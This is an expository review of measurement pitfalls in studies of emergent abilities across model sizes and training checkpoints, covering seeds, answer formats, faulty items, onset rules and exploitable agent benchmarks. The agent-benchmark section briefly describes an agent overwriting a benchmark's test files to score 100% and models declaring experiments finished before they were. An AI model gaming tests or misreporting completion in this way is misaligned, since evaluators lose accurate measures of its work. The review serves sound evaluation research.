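Most comparisons of model sizes use one training run per size, so a jump could also come from chance differences between runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually, except for an abrupt rise between two-layer and three-layer models.

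Training only one model per size can make a steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score over many runs rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. A researcher who trains one model per size would have a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%. The size at which the jump appeared would depend on chance, so another researcher could find it at a different size.

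To check whether exact match had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous score, the highest token loss in each answer, averaged over answers. The runs still formed two groups, which is evidence against the idea that a continuous score always turns a jump into a smooth curve. The result also weakens the idea that models acquire each ability at a fixed size. There may still be a minimum size, since one-layer models on a counting task never managed longer sequences than they had trained on, however wide the layer was.

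Zhao and colleagues also found a split on MMLU, but its cause is less clear. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about 500 million parameters, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the data, some models scored near 0% and others 25% or more. The split was also statistically significant in the models' loss (p < 0.001). Guessing would give 25%, so the models near 0% weren't producing valid answers. The split therefore depends at least partly on whether a model had relearned the answer format, and it may have little to do with knowledge of the exam subjects.

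Their grammar experiment doesn't have this problem. The models learned to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, or move the first auxiliary. With six layers, most seeds scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, and some scored 0% because they had learned to move the first auxiliary. A score of zero can therefore mean that a model consistently follows a different rule. These scores are from the end of training, so they don't show how quickly any single run changed.

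### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A total score can also stay flat because scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) compares 56 models on six tasks with reported jumps, after sorting each task's questions by difficulty. On the easiest questions, performance first improved with model size, then got worse, then improved steadily. On the hardest, it got worse before it improved. The two trends roughly canceled out until performance on the easy questions began to improve again, which is when the total began to rise.

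The way questions were sorted could exaggerate the gap between the groups. The study measured a question's difficulty by how well models below the threshold did on it, and then plotted the results of those same models, so a question that several of them got right by luck would count as easy. However, the same sorting did not produce the pattern on three tasks without a jump, so sorting alone probably doesn't explain it.

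Unlike the effect of long answers, this cause remains under the Brier score, which the study used, because the groups can still cancel when a continuous score is averaged over all the questions. Researchers have to look at the groups separately. In a checkpoint study, they could grade the questions' difficulty with a different model or training run from the one they plot.

### Practice on the test format

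Models also differ in how much practice they get on tasks that resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from leaked test questions. A developer might include question-and-answer data in pretraining, for instance, without using any question from the benchmark. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and fitted

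A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute in FLOPs (arithmetic operations), and r is the chance level, which is 25% on MMLU. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c_e, the point of emergence, and then rises at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at the same compute. The last term, ε, is random noise.

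Newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Every model was then tuned on the same task data for each test, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

The training data of most newer models is secret, so this result alone can't show that practice caused their lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues supported that explanation by recreating the gap. When they tuned only some of the older models, those models led the others by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Tuning all of them removed the lead. Evaluators usually score HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, by comparing the probabilities of complete answers, and newer models had no clear advantage with this method. When the team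 instead listed the options and asked for a letter, newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

The apparent threshold also moved when the team tuned older models on increasing numbers of multiple-choice questions and refitted the MMLU curve each time. The last column shows how well a straight line in log C fits the scores, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Practice questions | Compute at the point of emergence (FLOPs) | R² of a straight line |
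|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 0.95 |

With 64,000 questions, the compute threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly that of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to that of the 410-million-parameter model. Without tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU. A checkpoint study using the standard format would find flat scores for all of them, even though after tuning their scores rose with size much as those of other model families did.

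Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same kind of shift across checkpoints of three OpenLLaMA models. Weaker checkpoints rose above chance when tuned on more data. From how the threshold moved with the amount of data, they could predict where untuned models would begin to improve, in some cases from checkpoints trained with a quarter of the compute. This partly answers Wei's question about prediction, although the method relies on tuning rather than a smooth score.

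It is less clear whether tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. For MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have some evidence that it reveals knowledge the models already had. When they tested untuned models by comparing the probabilities of complete answers, MMLU scores rose more smoothly with compute. The case is weaker for GSM8K, because the 600,000 worked examples used for tuning could teach a model a lot of mathematics. An onset measured after tuning is the first point at which a model can learn the task from that data.

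The MMLU jump remained under the Brier score, as it did for Du and colleagues, but practice on the format shifted it considerably. So a jump that persists under a continuous score may still come from the answer format. Format can't fully explain Du and colleagues' results, though, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, and the threshold of about 2.2 also appeared on GSM8K, where models write out their answers.

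The same problem could arise within a single run. If a developer adds question-and-answer data late in pretraining, multiple-choice scores could jump at that point even if the model's knowledge has been growing steadily.

The chance term in the regression assumes that a model without the ability scores exactly r, and the estimated threshold can be wrong if it doesn't. Suppose some items are trivial, so that a model without the ability scores 35% on a four-option test, and accuracy then rises by ten points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^22 FLOPs. Extending the rising line back to 25% would put the threshold at 10^21, ten times too low. Snell and colleagues avoid this by estimating this baseline score from the data. They also found that tuning raised the baseline, which they attribute largely to models learning trivial features of the tuning data.

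### Faulty items under a continuous score

People debating the choice of score mostly assume that the test items are valid. A continuous score can show gradual progress that a pass-fail score hides, but it can't correct a faulty item. If the right answer is also the more common word, its log-probability will rise smoothly as the model learns word frequencies. If the answer key is wrong, the log-probability of the keyed answer may fall as the model improves. A program that copies an old result to every checkpoint can do so with either kind of score.

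In the textbook chapter on emergence, Zhao recommends several checks besides a continuous score, such as separating items by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them. These checks would help expose the effects of question mix and format. None directly verifies the answer key or confirms that someone ran the test at each checkpoint.

Even on a sound item, a continuous score can improve without any gain in ability, as Du and colleagues warn about the Brier score. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on option B of four, and B is right a quarter of the time. Its Brier score is 0 when B is right and 2 when B is wrong, for an average of 1.5. If the model learns only to spread its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75, but it still identifies the right answer no better than chance.

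Log-probability has a similar weakness, because the correct answer's log-probability can rise even when the model doesn't get better at choosing that answer. On three multiple-choice tasks, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* found that larger models gave higher log-probabilities to both the correct and the incorrect answers. If the log-probability of the right answer rises from −20 to −12 while that of a wrong answer rises from −19 to −11, the first number alone looks like steady progress, but the model still prefers the wrong answer by the same margin. Both may rise because the model has learned what answers of that kind look like.

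## Checkpoint records: what untrained and early models score

Published checkpoint records contain both false onsets and real results that look strange. Scores from untrained models or early checkpoints often help to tell the two apart.

### A delayed fall that looked like a gain

*Augustinian BabyLM* tests whether pictures can help a small language model learn words. In its seeded models, many words start with a vector computed from images of the things they name, while in its baseline models every word starts with a random vector. Both kinds train on the same text, about ten million words.

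One test was entity tracking, in which the model reads a text describing where some objects are and how they are moved, then picks the correct final state. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, the seeded models led the baseline by 17 points around step 1,000. The lead appeared with all three image-processing models that supplied the starting vectors, so it looked like a replicated early gain.

Untrained models score about 42% on this test, well above chance. The study uses masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. To score an answer, a program hides each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens. According to the study, these totals depend partly on how long the answer options are and how common their words are, so the right option can score highest without any tracking. Training then removed this accidental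 advantage, and in the seeded models scores fell about 1,000 steps later.

The table below shows how that produces a spike. The 42% start and the 17-point lead come from the study, and the other numbers are made up.

| | Step 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 42% | 22% | 22% |
| Seeded model | 42% | 39% | 22% |
| Seeded model's lead | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Neither model ever improves, but a plot of the lead rises from zero to 17 points, and a rule that dates an advantage to the first ten-point lead would place it at step 1,000. When the lead returned to zero, the baseline would seem to have caught up. Testing at step 0 reveals the problem only if researchers look at each model's score, because a lead of zero at that step looks normal.

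Another warning sign was that items with five operations scored highest and items with none scored lowest, although more operations should make an item harder. This was true at every checkpoint, including the last, so the trained models' scores are suspect too. The lead also peaked at only 1.0 and 1.7 points with the two larger vocabularies. Agreement between the three sets of image vectors was weak evidence of a real gain, because all three comparisons used the same faulty scoring. The study doesn't report scores corrected for answer length, so the exact source of the 42% is still uncertain. It excludes entity tracking from its conclusions and checks its other sentence-comparison tests at step 0.

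A second test passed that check. It measures, for example, whether a model assigns a higher probability to "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". Untrained models scored between 49% and 51%. Each pair of nouns appears in two mirrored items, so a model that always favors "cucumber" gets one right and one wrong. The seeded model took the lead within the first million words in each of three training runs and finished 2.2 to 2.9 points ahead. This gain is small but probably real.

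In one run, the seeded model scored 5.1 points above the baseline on items where the seeded noun was the right answer, and 4.9 points below it where the seeded noun was wrong. It had become more likely to choose seeded nouns whether or not they were correct. An unmirrored test, with only the first kind of item, would have shown a false gain, even if untrained models had scored 50% on it.

### A score that falls below chance and recovers

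A model can start at chance and fall below it before improving. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia models unfinished sentences that mention one name twice and another once. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and John hands a drink to someone. The right continuation is Mary, the name that appears once. Dahiya and Blondin compared the probabilities of the two names, so guessing scores 50%.

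Accuracy began near 50%, fell well below that within the first 2,000 steps, and later rose to nearly 100%. The last column of the table shows the result of an experiment described below.

| Pythia model | Step with lowest accuracy | Accuracy there | Accuracy there after adding one mature component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 2,000 | 31.7% | 68.7% |
| 410 million | 2,000 | 29.3% | 89.3% |
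| 1 billion | 1,000 | 36.3% | 81.0% |

The low accuracy recurred in nine retrained versions of the 160-million-parameter model, whose lowest scores ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. In the original run, accuracy was 34.2% with new names and sentence templates. The model was still getting better at predicting ordinary text, with its loss falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to the order in which two kinds of attention heads develop. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current position. Some copy the repeated name forward, which makes it more probable. In the finished model, another head counteracts this by making it less probable. At the lowest point of the dip, the copying heads were already active, but the suppressing head was not. In the 160-million-parameter model, the suppressing head gave less than 1% of its attention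 to the second mention of the repeated name at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training.

They tested this account by changing the models. When they replaced the copying heads' output with its average over prompts that had no repeated name, the preference moved toward the right name in every model. When they changed which name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' support moved to the new name. They also copied the mature suppressing head's weights into the model at its lowest point. This raised accuracy well above 50%, as the table shows, but closed only 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final models' preferences. They don't know why copying develops first.

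The recovery could easily be mistaken for the ability's first appearance. Suppose a researcher tests every 1,000 steps from step 2,000 and dates the ability to the first score above 50%. That checkpoint is a reasonable date for when the model became better than guessing, but the model began using the names in the sentence earlier. A model that picks the wrong name 68% of the time is already using them, since reversing its answers would give a score of 68%. Measuring the gain from the lowest score rather than from 50% also inflates it from about 50 points to nearly 70.

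The dip also depends on the scoring method. When the 160-million-parameter model was at its lowest point, its most probable next word was neither name on 98.67% of prompts. Exact-match scoring would therefore have given it at most 1.33%, and the dip would have looked like an ordinary flat start.

Widely spaced tests would probably miss when the ability appears. Liu and colleagues included a version of this task as one of their 91 and tested models roughly every 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 Pythia steps. A study that began testing at step 10,000 would probably find the ability already there, so its row would be left-censored.

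Pythia's own checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, so even they place the lowest point only between steps 1,000 and 3,000. To locate it more precisely, the pair trained another 160-million-parameter model and released it as *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026). They saved it every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000, then every 200 steps to step 10,000. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850.

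That figure gives the timing of the dip in the new run only. The official model was already recovering at step 3,000, so its lowest point probably came earlier. The two runs' losses also differed by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 at the checkpoints compared from step 2,000 on. Replacing the copying heads' output helped in the dense run too, which still supports the copying account, although the effect was less than a quarter as large as in the official model.

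Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest score can exaggerate a dip, since some of that low score may be luck. Dahiya and Blondin guarded against this by choosing the checkpoint with one set of names and measuring accuracy with another. Accuracy was lowest at the same checkpoint for both sets.

### Questions chosen because they improved late

The same problem arises when researchers search a large test for questions that improved suddenly. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 120 checkpoints of a 65-billion-parameter model on the 1,319 math word problems in GSM8K and divided the checkpoints into six periods of 20. To find "emergent" abilities, they looked for questions whose score in the last period was far above their average over all six. They kept only those the model got right at least 90% of the time in the last period.

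They list nine such questions. The table shows three of them and the average of all nine.

| Question | Period 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1141 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| No. 741 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 50% | 100% |
| No. 466 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 95% |
| Average of all nine | 1% | 8% | 13% | 19% | 56% | 96% |

The average of the nine rose from 19% to 96% over the last two periods. The score on the whole test rose in a nearly straight line.

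Selection alone can produce this contrast. Suppose a test has 1,200 questions, and a model learns 100 of them in each of six periods and never forgets any. Its total score rises by 8.3 points per period and ends at 50%. For a question learned in period k, the last-period score exceeds the six-period average by (k − 1)/6. This lead is zero for questions learned in the first period, 67 points for those learned in the fifth, and 83 points for those learned in the sixth. The 100 questions with the largest leads are therefore the ones learned last. Their average score jumps from 0% to 100% in the final period, although the model learned at the same rate throughout.

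The largest lead among the nine K2 questions is 67 points, the same as for a question learned in period 5 of this example. *LLM360 K2* also found that the test questions were spread fairly evenly by the number of checkpoints at which the model got them right. Both results fit a model that learned new questions at a steady rate.

Luck can add to the effect. Suppose the model's true success rate on each of 300 questions rises from 70% in period 5 to 80% in period 6. If results at different checkpoints are independent, the model will score 50% or less in period 5 and 90% or more in period 6 on about three of the 300. A search for late jumps would find those three. But luck is an unlikely explanation for question 1141, where the model went from two right answers in 20 to 16 in 20.

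The report doesn't test for selection, and it presents these findings as preliminary observations. Choosing questions on half of the checkpoints and scoring them on the other half would remove much of the luck, but not the preference for questions learned late. To find out whether learning sped up near the end, researchers would need to count how many questions the model learned in each period.

The same section lists "disappearing" abilities, which the team found by searching for questions that the model often got right earlier in training but rarely at the end. In one question, a daycare worker earns $30 every day, works an entire week and spends $100. The answer key is based on seven days of pay, which leaves $110, but late in training the model counted only five, which leaves $50. The report notes that five days is arguably right, so the score may have fallen because the answer key is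 doubtful rather than because the model lost an ability.

Another decline looks more like a real loss. At all 20 checkpoints in period 3, the model solved a question about eating two-fifths of 60 oranges, but it did so at only one checkpoint in period 6. In a sample answer, it calculated two-fifths of 60 as 48. This shows only that the model got worse at one question, since the search would tend to find any question on which its results happened to decline.

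### How the onset rule changes the order of abilities

The choice of onset rule can change conclusions even when no one has selected unusual rows. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the order of task onsets was much less similar across models under relative thresholds than under absolute ones. The table shows how widely that similarity varied from one pair of models to another.

| Onset rule | Average correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
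|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the task's maximum score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the task's maximum score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Under the relative rules, some pairs of models hardly agreed. The constructed example below shows how this can happen. Each cell gives a model's scores at three checkpoints.

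| Task | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 60%, 90%, 100% | 20%, 55%, 80% |
| Forming a plural | 10%, 60%, 90% | 5%, 20%, 55% |
| Reversing a word | 0%, 20%, 80% | 4%, 4%, 5% |

With a threshold of 50%, both models learn copying first and plurals second. The strong model learns reversing last and the weak model never learns it, so reversing ranks last for both. With a threshold of half the maximum score, the strong model's order stays the same, but the weak model seems to learn reversing first, because its score of 4% is more than half its maximum of 5%. The rank correlation between the two models' orders falls from 1 to −0.5. The weak model's reversing scores may be just noise.

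This is a good reason to prefer an absolute threshold when some models never learn some tasks. But high agreement between models doesn't show that the onset dates are right, since trivial items can give every model the same false onset. Liu and colleagues write that their absolute thresholds are above chance on every task, but the 50% threshold, which gave the highest agreement, is not above chance on their true-or-false tasks.

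Low agreement also doesn't prove that relative thresholds are useless, because two models may really differ in when they make most of their progress on a task. Comparing the rules only on tasks both models eventually learn would show how much of the disagreement comes from rows like the weak model's reversing scores.

### Large swings between neighboring checkpoints

Most onset rules assume that a model keeps an ability once it has it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports large swings in scores that may look like testing errors but appear to be real. One of its tests shows a model a few sums whose correct answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the sequence answers 4. OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training,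 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Random sampling can't explain the zero, because the program compared the probabilities of the two answers instead of sampling one. The team also averaged results over four random seeds. An unchanged-model control would measure any remaining variation, but several other checks suggest it is small compared with an 81-point swing.

Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets, scored with the same method, changed smoothly during training. A damaged checkpoint or a general scoring fault would probably have disturbed those results too. The swings also remained when the team plotted the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers, so they don't come only from near-ties that a tiny change could flip.

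Training checkpoints for one more step on a randomly chosen document hardly changed the probabilities, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them. In a related test, where the examples swap the labels of positive and negative reviews, results on two paraphrased versions of the same dataset rose and fell together, so the exact wording of a few items probably did not cause the swings.

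A large number of test questions would be weaker evidence than it seems, because every question in the sums test contains the same trap. A model that follows the sequence gets them all wrong, so the whole test behaves much like a single question. If errors were independent instead, a model with a true accuracy of 81% would almost never get even 20 questions in a row wrong.

Wen and colleagues suggest that models switch between separate internal procedures, one for copying patterns and one for doing the task, and that recent training data determines which one they use. In a small experiment, they continued training an intermediate checkpoint on different selections of text. The swings continued with random text, but the model settled into one behavior when the text was chosen to favor it. This supports the idea that the data plays a role. Their evidence for separate procedures is weaker, because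 it comes mostly from the models' answers. Dahiya and Blondin, by contrast, changed individual components and measured the effects.

When a row swings like this, its onset depends heavily on the test schedule and the rule used to define onset. Testing only at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would show a steady 81%. Under a rule requiring three passes in a row, the three results above would not qualify, and the onset might be dated much later. Reporting both the first pass and the last failure would be more informative than a single date.

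Other rows never change. The September version of *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a letter-counting test with a similar trap, on which OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. A wrong answer key could produce the same row. But the 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly more often on the same prompts, so the test can be passed, and the smaller model's near-zero scores probably reflect a real tendency to follow the pattern.

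### Grammar errors that last

Rows that stay below chance can also be informative if the items are sound. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* followed a small model through training on 100 million words and tested it on the 67 categories of BLiMP, each with 1,000 sentence pairs. It compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct and incorrect sentences in the first 30% of checkpoints and in the last 30%.

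The model favored the correct sentences in both periods in 34 categories. In nine, it favored the incorrect sentences at first and the correct ones later. The study classes the other 24 as wrong from early training to the end, although according to its notes, the model later favored the correct sentences in one of them.

The proposed explanation is that the model first learns which words often follow each other, and these frequencies sometimes favor the wrong sentence. One category includes the correct sentence "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and the incorrect "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating". A model that used only neighboring words would therefore score the incorrect sentence higher. To get the pair right, it has to detect that "about to talk to" leaves the sentence unfinished.

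The researchers' review of the 24 categories suggests that only some are good evidence of a persistent error. They judged that in five, the correct and incorrect sentences differ in ways unrelated to the grammar rule or are semantically odd. One pair contrasts "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to", and "gone to" is far more common for reasons largely unrelated to the rule. In another five, the model barely distinguished the two kinds of sentence. Word-pair frequencies seemed to explain the error in 12 of the remaining 14. These were the judgments of researchers who had proposed the explanation themselves and had not yet tested it with a word-pair model.

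The scoring method adds some uncertainty. For each category, the study sums the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a sentence is) of all the correct sentences and compares it with the sum for the incorrect ones. A few sentences with extremely high perplexity could therefore make a whole category count as wrong even if the model got most of its pairs right.

The same explanation raises doubts about the early successes. Of the 34 categories that the model got right from the start, 30 were clear enough to judge by the study's assessment, and word-pair frequencies favored the correct sentence in all 30. A model could pass these without learning the grammar rule, so early success may only show that it has learned which words often appear together. The "Patrick" category is a better test of grammar, because a model that relies on common word pairs will fail it.

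## Tests that idle agents, random agents or a change of answer format can pass

An untrained language model can beat chance without any ability, as the 42% score on entity tracking showed. Similarly, a program that does nothing or acts at random can pass some tasks in tests of agents, which are models that act over many steps by calling tools or clicking on web pages. The opposite fault is also common, where a model has the ability but writes its answers in a form that the scorer rejects. If training then teaches the model the right form, its score can jump with little change in the ability.

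None of the studies below tested a long series of checkpoints, so none can show when a capability first appeared. Three compare a model before and after further training, so each covers only two checkpoints. The other four involve no training, but they show faults that would also affect a checkpoint study using the same tests.

### Tasks that an idle agent passes

τ-bench tests whether an agent can serve the customers of an airline or a shop while following the company's rules. The agent talks with a customer, looks up records and may change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state and, on some tasks, checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that quit immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and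 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

The idle agent passes tasks in which the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, finds that a refund isn't allowed, and refuses, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An idle agent also leaves the database unchanged, and it passes because these tasks don't require the reply to contain any particular text.

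Such a task can still be useful. For an agent that readily cancels tickets, it tests whether the agent also knows when to refuse. It is trivial only for a model that takes no action, but an early checkpoint that can't yet use the tools may be exactly that. If r is the share of impossible requests on which the model leaves the database alone, and s is the share of the other tasks that it solves, then

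airline score = 0.38r + 0.62s.

The constructed example below follows a model that first learns to use the tools and only later learns when to refuse.

| Checkpoint | Impossible requests passed (r) | Other tasks solved (s) | Airline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | 78% |

The model improves fairly steadily on the possible tasks, but its total score falls and then jumps by 32 points. A threshold of 35% puts the onset at the first checkpoint, when the model can't do anything. Requiring several passes in a row would not help, because an idle agent scores 38% every time.

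Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that printed the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes came from tasks that require a piece of text, sometimes as short as "4", because the scorer checks only that the text appears somewhere in the reply.

"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" examined ten agent benchmarks and found that in seven, passing a task did not reliably correspond to having the intended ability. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, some questions have "N/A" as the right answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, one task asks for a program that computes x − 2 and replaces negative results with zero. If the random test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right output is always zero, so a program that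 ignores its input and returns zeros will pass.

On SWE-Lancer, a test of software engineering, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing any task. This takes some skill, but not the ability to fix software. If a model learned to do this during training, its score would jump to 100% at the next checkpoint.

### Scores from random actions

A random agent shows how much of a score comes from taking valid actions without a plan. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, ran one on ten psychology experiments that agents complete in a web browser, such as recognizing pictures and choosing between gambles. It pressed a random valid key on every trial, in ten sessions per experiment. The benchmark combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

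total = 100 × (0.15 × completion + 0.35 × accuracy + 0.50 × human-like patterns).

One human-like pattern is cooperating in a repeated game after the other player cooperates. The random agent averaged 1.000 for completion, 0.159 for accuracy, 0.184 for patterns and 31.3 in total. Its totals on single experiments ranged from 23.9 to 40.9.

More than half of that average comes from completing the experiments. Completion is worth 15 points on eight of the experiments and about 23 on the other two, which have no accuracy score. None of the four models in the main comparison matched the random agent on completion, and the best averaged 0.936. Of the 233 model sessions that failed a completion check, 191 ended because the model declared the experiment finished before it was. A checkpoint study that used completion to measure ability would rank the random agent above all four models.

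The random agent's score of 0.184 for patterns probably comes more from half credit than from statistical tests that came out significant by luck, the explanation Fernandez and colleagues give. A pattern earns 1 if the effect is significant in the expected direction and 0.5 if it is in that direction but not significant. With no real effect, results would go in the expected direction about half of the time, which is worth 0.25 on average. Tests that came out significant by luck would add only 0.01 to 0.03. The observed score is below 0.25, perhaps because random play meets some criteria less than half of the time.

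In an earlier run, the random agent had passed four criteria too easily. The team tightened two and dropped a third in Tiny Alchemy, a game about combining elements to discover new ones, and replaced the fourth, which was in an experiment with repeated games. After the changes, the random agent scored zero for patterns in Tiny Alchemy and passed each of the benchmark's criteria in fewer than half of its sessions.

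The team also removed a criterion that no agent could pass. It tested for reluctance to intervene in moral dilemmas but used only four trials. Even if all four went the same way, the probability under random choice would be 0.5^4 = 0.0625, above the cutoff of 0.05. In a checkpoint study, every checkpoint would fail this criterion, regardless of what the model had learned.

A model can also score below random play. In a foraging experiment, where the agent decides when to leave one patch of food for another, the random agent averaged 32.6 and the four models averaged between 24.9 and 30.2. The models almost never left a patch, so they matched the best decision less often than random choices did. If a later checkpoint started leaving patches at random, its score would rise without any gain in judgment.

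Random actions can do better still when a task only requires reaching a goal at some point. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 43 small grid worlds to test whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar world works. In the planning tasks, the agent first explores a world and then must bring part of the grid into a target state. An agent with no memory that chose at random among six kinds of action reached the target within 1,000 steps with a mean probability of 0.399. It always succeeded in nine worlds and never in 13, so its average in the other 21 was about 0.39.

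The step limit has a large effect on this figure, because the program checks for the target after every step. Suppose each random step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching it. The probability of success is then

1 − 0.9995^1000 ≈ 39%

within 1,000 steps, but only about 5% within 100. A model early in reinforcement learning may act almost at random. With the longer limit, it could pass about 40% of these tasks before it had learned anything about the worlds, and the nine easiest worlds would be trivial items that it passed at every checkpoint.

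The 13 worlds where the random agent failed are more likely to contain live items. Its failure isn't enough to show this, because it would also fail a task whose target can't be reached. Unreachable targets are less of a concern here because the human reference score, set at the 80th percentile of participants on each task, was close to the maximum.

### Correct answers that the scorer misses

A model can fail every item at the start of training because of how it formats its answers. Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, tested Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning it on 353 worked examples. The test has 200 reasoning tasks, such as spotting a logical fallacy. On 167 of them, a program looks for a final line that starts with "ANSWER:" and fails the response if it can't find one. The base model scored 0 out of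 200, although spot checks found responses that reached the right answer through correct reasoning but left out the line.

Strozzi then reran the base model and had a stronger language model grade every response, whatever its format. The base model now scored 85%, or 84% when the prompt included a written procedure for the task. Under the same grading, the fine-tuned model scored 92% without the procedure and 98.5% with it, so fine-tuning added 7 and 14.5 points. Under the original scoring, the fine-tuned model got 83.5% and 88%, so the same training would have appeared to create the ability from nothing.

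The missing line can't fully explain the base model's score of zero, because a language model already graded the other 33 tasks in the original scoring, and the base model failed those too. Something else probably went wrong in that run. The grading model had also written the test tasks and the training examples, which could bias it toward the fine-tuned model, but a second grader from another company agreed with it on at least 93% of responses.

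A fault like this can make a false jump look especially convincing, because all the items that failed for lack of the line will start passing together when the model learns to write it. The model's answers really do change, and may change suddenly, but the change is in their format.

Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, measured how much of a large gain came with a change in format. They gave 5,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH test to two checkpoints of a multilingual model, from before and after a round of reinforcement learning. Models conventionally use a typesetting command to put their final answers in a box.

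| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a boxed answer | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy when boxed | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy when not boxed | 1.5% | 11.4% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the two accuracy rates, weighted by how often each kind of response occurs:

before: 0.552 × 0.911 + 0.448 × 0.015 ≈ 0.51,

after: 0.916 × 0.926 + 0.084 × 0.114 ≈ 0.86.

Raj and colleagues attribute 33.1 of the 34.8 points gained to more frequent boxing, 1.4 to higher accuracy among boxed answers and 0.3 to unboxed answers. The exact split depends on which change the calculation applies first, but more frequent boxing accounts for nearly all of the gain in either order.

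This doesn't prove that the model could already solve the problems. Raj and colleagues caution that the unboxed answers may have been wrong, and that the set of problems with boxed answers may have changed during training. The figures fit two extreme cases. In one, the model could solve about 91% of all the problems from the start but boxed only 55% of its answers, so its true accuracy rose by one or two points. In the other, it boxed an answer mainly when it could solve the problem and failed nearly all the rest, so its true accuracy rose by about 35 points. Grading every response by its meaning would help distinguish these cases, but the team has not done this.

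The model's reasoning was removed before the response was searched for a box, as it is in scoring. Searching the whole response instead changes the earlier checkpoint's accuracy among boxed answers by nearly five points.

With only two checkpoints, the study can't show whether boxing became common gradually or suddenly. If accuracy among boxed answers stayed near 92% throughout, a 70% threshold would put the onset at the checkpoint where the model boxed about 76% of its answers. In the first extreme case, that date would have almost nothing to do with the model's mathematical ability.

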